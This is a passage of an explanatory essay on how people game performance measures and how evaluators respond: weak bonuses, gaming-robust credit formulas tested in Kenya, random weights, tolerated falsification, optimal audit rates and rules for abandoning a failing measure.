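| 0° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.33 |

A bonus rate of 1 is ideal for a perfect measure, useless when the angle between the measure and the goal is 60°, and harmful at larger angles. Baker's argument for a lower rate is separate from Frankel and Kartik's case for under-using gamed data. Their evaluator gives the data less weight to keep it informative, whereas Baker's employer should lower the bonus rate even if the record is perfectly accurate, because the bonus rewards the wrong kind of effort.

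The two models predict different effects from weak incentives. Without a bonus, Baker's agent does nothing, while Holmström and Milgrom's teacher still works 40 hours. Fixed pay therefore suits people who would do decent work without a bonus. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) cites research by Rasul and colleagues that found autonomy worked better than heavy measurement in the civil service. But English hospitals had left some patients waiting for more than a year before the government threatened managers' jobs, so a gentler policy might have left them waiting longer.

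An employer can sometimes avoid the choice by dividing the work differently. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A company could pay commission to the staff who find new customers and a salary to those who look after existing ones. The first group would have less unmeasured work to neglect, although they might still sign up customers who will cause trouble later.

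Manheim also suggests rewarding agents for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. This removes the reason to chase extreme scores, which are often the least reliable. But the standard can create a new problem. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have worked more than before.

A more cautious option is to collect the measure without attaching rewards to it, for example to find strong performers who could help weaker ones. But it can be hard to keep such a measure free of consequences. British schools introduced a phonics check to find children at risk of reading difficulties, and it quickly became a way to judge teachers and schools.

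### A formula that expects gaming

An evaluator can safely rely more on a measure that is harder to game. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a way to build such a measure in Kenya, where some lenders set credit limits according to how people use their phones. Borrowers learn which habits raise their limits, and lenders face growing fraud as a result. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults then had a loan of this general kind.

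Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded participants' phone habits, but not the content of calls or messages, and paid participants according to a formula. The 2020 version of the paper reports 1,557 participants.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit. Each week, the app offered randomly chosen participants a reward for one habit, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text they sent, and offered others none. They also held focus groups on how to change the habits and discussed the methods with participants, to imitate what borrowers would eventually work out for themselves.

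The number of texts was very easy to inflate. Offering one more US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts that week, while offering one more cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. People also differed a lot in gaming ability: someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then made two kinds of formula for predicting traits such as income. The standard kind used the habits that predicted a trait best when nobody had a reason to change them. The robust kind used weights that should predict best after people had responded to the formula, so it relied less on habits that were easy to change. In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if their phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the exact formula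 and a calculator for trying out habits.

Standard formulas performed 23% worse when they were revealed, and robust formulas performed 9.3% worse. The standard errors were 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the exact size of each loss is uncertain, but the robust formulas lost less.

The robust formula gives up little accuracy, at least according to the researchers' model of how people behave. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare its expected error with the standard formula's. For income, the robust formula's expected error is 0.3% larger if participants don't know the formula, and 7% smaller if they do. For scores on an intelligence test, the two formulas perform almost equally well either way.

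The experiment probably overstates the benefit for a typical measure. According to the appendix, the researchers preferred traits for which the two formulas differed substantially, and these tend to be the traits most sensitive to gaming. A formula can also resist gaming and still be inaccurate. In the 2020 version, the phone habits explained only about 2% of the differences in income between participants, so a lender who used them to judge income would usually be wrong.

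An evaluator also needs a large experiment to find out how people respond. The researchers tried a cheaper method, asking online workers and experts how hard each habit would be to change. A formula based on this survey achieved about four-fifths of the expected improvement for income but none for intelligence.

### Why a cleaner measure can attract more gaming

*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows mathematically that the effect of partly cleaning a measure depends on how the measure affects rewards. Partial cleaning can increase gaming where scores determine prices, such as wages or interest rates, but in the paper's model it always reduces average gaming where people are ranked by score for a fixed number of places, as at a selective university.

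In a simplified version of the argument, a worker's score is quality plus k times gaming, so a smaller k means a cleaner measure. Workers vary as much in natural flair for gaming as in quality, and any of them can game more with extra effort. Employers set each worker's pay equal to the quality they expect given the score. If k is 3, quality accounts for only 10% of the variation in scores, so employers pay 0.1 more for each extra point. A unit of gaming adds three points and therefore raises pay by 0.3.

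Now suppose a reform reduces k to 1. A unit of gaming then adds only one point, but quality accounts for half the variation in scores, so employers pay 0.5 per point. Gaming becomes more profitable because employers pay five times as much per point, while each unit of gaming adds only two-thirds fewer points.

| Points added by a unit of gaming (k) | Variation due to quality | Extra pay from a unit of gaming | Gain in rank from a unit of gaming |
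|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies to a university with a fixed number of places. It shows how far a unit of gaming moves an applicant, measured in standard deviations of all scores. The university fills the same number of places however much it trusts the scores, so extra trust doesn't increase the reward. Cleaning the measure brings scores closer together, so each point moves an applicant past more rivals, but gaming also adds fewer points, and this second effect is larger.

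The employers in this example still learn more as the measure gets cleaner, even while gaming increases, but workers waste more effort on gaming. A lender that can only slightly improve a badly gamed credit score might therefore expect more gaming at first, and could limit it by not making its terms depend more heavily on the score. The result is so far theoretical, and it would be useful to know whether real lenders adjust their trust as smoothly as assumed in the model.

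### Keeping agents guessing

People can't easily game a measure they don't know. Manheim describes how an evaluator can keep the measure secret, choose parts of it at random, or set the criteria after people have done the work. Exams combine secrecy with a clear goal, since pupils know the syllabus but not the questions.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) analyse random weights in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, but only the agent knows which is easier. Suppose a teacher has 30 hours to divide between maths and reading. An hour on maths would add $20 to a bonus based only on maths, and an hour on reading would add $18 to one based only on reading. If the school announces that each subject counts for half, the teacher earns the most, $300, by spending every hour on maths.

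Suppose instead that the school tosses a coin at the end of the year to choose which subject determines the whole bonus. A teacher who spends every hour on maths gets either $600 or nothing, an average of $300. One who divides the time equally gets either $300 or $270, an average of $285. Many teachers would give up $15 on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing, so they would teach both subjects.

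The method depends on agents' dislike of risk, and this is also its main drawback. A teacher who doesn't mind gambling will still teach only maths, while a more cautious teacher may need higher pay to accept the job. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that random weights are most likely to beat a transparent scheme when the employer badly needs both tasks and the agent only slightly prefers one. If maths were three times as profitable, the coin toss would affect the teacher's choice much less.

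Random weights can also treat people unfairly. Two teachers may work equally hard, and one may lose a bonus because the subject picked by coin toss was the other's better one. Choosing criteria afterwards is a more serious problem because a manager could pick those that favour a friend. Manheim proposes limiting this discretion by publishing a list of possible measures in advance and letting an uninvolved third party decide which to drop or how to weight them. Agents would still wait longer to learn how they had done, which makes it harder to improve.

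A secret formula tends to become known as people compare who received rewards. Secrecy also favours anyone with a friend who knows the formula. In some cases it may conflict with the law. Björkegren and colleagues point out that European data protection rules require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. A rejected borrower who can't see the formula can't easily challenge a mistake or learn what to change.

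Many companies keep their formula secret and change it when they notice gaming. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this process in a case they chose to show how badly it could go. A formula that ignored gaming had an average squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Refitting it to the new data reduced the error to 626, and another update to about 8. A robust formula would have had an error of about 2 from the start. When the simulated company used only the latest data for each update, it kept switching between high and low weights on the same habit and never settled. Frankel and Kartik's example did settle, so repeated updates can work, but people are still subject to bad decisions in the meantime.

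Using several measures is fairer than using a secret one, because agents can know all of them. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing, and even a crude measure of art would relieve some of the pressure to drop it. Extra measures help most when agents would have to game them in different ways. Testing six subjects instead of two does little to prevent cheating if a pupil can copy in all six, and it takes time away from lessons. The evaluator also has to work out how people might game each new measure.

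### Why the best rule may allow some falsification

All these methods try to make gaming less attractive, but an evaluator can sometimes make better decisions with a rule that some people will satisfy with false or inflated scores. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) analyses rules for cases where falsifying a score is possible but has drawbacks for the person doing it. For example, parents give false addresses to get children into popular schools, and doctors put patients on stronger treatments to move them up the organ waiting list. The paper shows that the best rule may involve asking people to submit falsified scores.

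In an example from Shrivastava and colleagues, a lender raises its threshold to cancel out gaming. The lender wants to accept exactly those applicants whose true score is at least 60, so it requires 70 points. This works only because deserving applicants inflate their scores by up to 10 points.

To stop all falsification, the lender would have to ensure that an extra point never gained an applicant more than it cost. If a loan is worth 1 to every applicant and each extra point costs 0.1, the chance of approval could rise by at most 10 percentage points per point, for example steadily from zero at 55 to 100% at 65. Everybody would submit a true score, but someone with a score of 58 would have a 30% chance of getting a loan they shouldn't have, and someone with 62 would have a 30% chance of missing one they deserved. Frankel and Kartik's rule for safety certificates had a similar drawback,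 because it prevented faking only by giving some credit to firms the evaluator knew were unsafe.

If there are 100 applicants for each point of true score, the honest rule makes about 250 mistakes on average, half of them wrongful approvals and half wrongful refusals. The strict threshold makes none, but about 1,000 deserving applicants inflate their scores, which costs them in total as much as 500 loans are worth to them. A lender who ignores that cost will prefer the strict threshold, but one who cares about the applicants should prefer it only if a mistake does at least twice as much harm as a loan is worth to an applicant.

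Perez-Richet and Skreta call falsification that improves decisions *productive*. Their argument depends on deserving applicants needing to inflate their scores less than undeserving ones do. If undeserving applicants could add 30 points as easily as deserving ones could add 10, the strict threshold would let in undeserving applicants. A rule that openly relies on falsification might also teach people that false documents are normal, and the lender's calculation leaves out that effect.

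### How much cheating should an auditor leave alone?

An evaluator who can detect false reports by auditing them may still do best to allow some cheating. Suppose each agent has one chance to cheat. The gains from cheating follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50, so small gains are common and large ones are rare. Each cheat does as much harm as the cheater gains. An audit costs 100 and always detects cheating, and the penalty is 500.

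If the evaluator audits a random fraction p of cases, a cheater expects to pay a penalty of 500p. Agents therefore cheat only if they would gain more than that. The evaluator wants to minimise the harm from cheating plus the cost of audits, which averages

50(1 + 10p)e^(−10p) + 100p

per case. Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and the penalty doesn't count as a cost because the money only changes hands.

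| Share of cases audited | Share of agents who cheat | Harm per case | Audit cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 5% | 61% | 45.5 | 5 | 50.5 |
| 10% | 37% | 36.8 | 10 | 46.8 |
| 25% | 8% | 14.4 | 25 | 39.4 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 2.0 | 50 | 52.0 |

The best policy is to audit about 25% of cases and leave about 8% of agents cheating. Auditing half of all cases nearly ends cheating but costs more than doing nothing. A few audits can also be worse than none, because they deter the agents with the least to gain from cheating. Auditing 5% of cases deters 39% of agents, but their cheating would have done only 9% of the harm.

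The evaluator has to keep auditing even when the audits look wasteful. With 25% of cases audited, more than nine audits in ten find nothing, and the average audit costs 100 but brings in only 41 in penalties. An audit office that had to pay for itself would cut back to about 16% of cases, which would raise cheating to 20% and the total to 42.

Doubling the penalty to 1,000 would let the evaluator audit only 18% of cases, leave 3% of agents cheating and reduce the total to 24. In practice, however, auditors sometimes accuse innocent people, who would also face the larger penalty. Officials may also be unwilling to impose it, as the Soviet authorities often were when experienced managers were scarce.

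Governments tolerate a good deal of cheating. The US Internal Revenue Service projected in 2024 that about $696 billion of the tax owed for 2022, or about 15%, had not been paid voluntarily and on time. It expected to recover about $90 billion of that eventually. The $696 billion includes honest mistakes and late payments as well as evasion. The 15% is a share of money rather than people, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8% who still cheat in the example. Those cheats do 29% of the harm that would occur without audits.

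The 15% doesn't show that the United States has chosen the right number of audits. Congress sets the tax agency's budget for many reasons, and auditors examine well under 1% of individual returns. Most people's taxes are accurate because somebody else reports their income. The agency estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 55% of the kinds of income that nobody else reports. For wages, this second source of information deters most of the misreporting that audits deter in the example. It also requires employers to keep records and gives workers less privacy.

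### Checking results and knowing when to stop

Audits can confirm that a record is true, but an accurate record may still reflect gaming, as Hanoi's tail count did. The evaluator therefore also needs an independent check on the goal, such as an unrewarded test for a random sample of pupils. This can be cheap because it doesn't have to measure individual performance. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Testing 400 random pupils each year would usually estimate the average to within about 1.5 points, so a three-point fall between two years would probably not be due to chance.

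Manheim recommends planning such checks before introducing the measure. People can think of ways to game a proposed measure, then decide what evidence would reveal each one. If a company fears that a sales bonus will encourage its staff to pressure customers, it can watch for a fall in repeat purchases. It can also set a date for reviewing the bonus, so that nobody has to prove there is a crisis to get a review. But a rule against every trick people can imagine would leave honest staff with little room for judgement.

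The people who write and check the rules should not depend on good results, the way LIBOR's banks and senior Lithuanian researchers did. Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good result, but they may know less about the work and, like MedPAC, may have no power to change anything. One way to give a check more force is to announce in advance that a bad result will suspend the reward until somebody explains it.

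Neth proposes a similar rule for optimisation in general. An evaluator should pursue the best available measure and stop if things get worse. The evaluator can then look for a better measure and start again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest a more ambitious method, which keeps changing the measure to follow whichever features matter most and least at the time. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all that would hardly need a substitute for the goal. Neth's rule requires the evaluator only to tell whether things are improving or getting worse.

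Neth acknowledges that even that may be too much to ask. If the measure leaves out things that are hard to observe, the evaluator may not notice them declining. The harm may also take time to appear. Suppose the goal starts at 100, rises by 2 a year for three years and then falls by 3 a year, and reliable figures arrive two years late. The evaluator first sees a fall in the sixth year, when the goal has already dropped to 97. Stopping then prevents further losses, but the evaluator would have done better never to start.

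The evaluator also has to work out why things are getting worse. In Neth's model, the optimiser causes every change, but a real school system might decline because of a recession or an epidemic. Suppose English hospital waits had grown by 20 days after the government introduced its targets, while Scottish waits grew by 48. A minister who looked only at England might have abandoned targets that were helping. A comparison group makes this mistake less likely, but a government that introduces a policy everywhere at once doesn't have one.

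Neth considers the rule plausible for public policy but notes that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep a failing measure. Stopping can also do damage. Regulators feared this with LIBOR because so many contracts depended on it. An evaluator can make stopping easier by trying a measure in a few places first, or by running the old one alongside it. Both options delay any benefits, and running two systems costs more.
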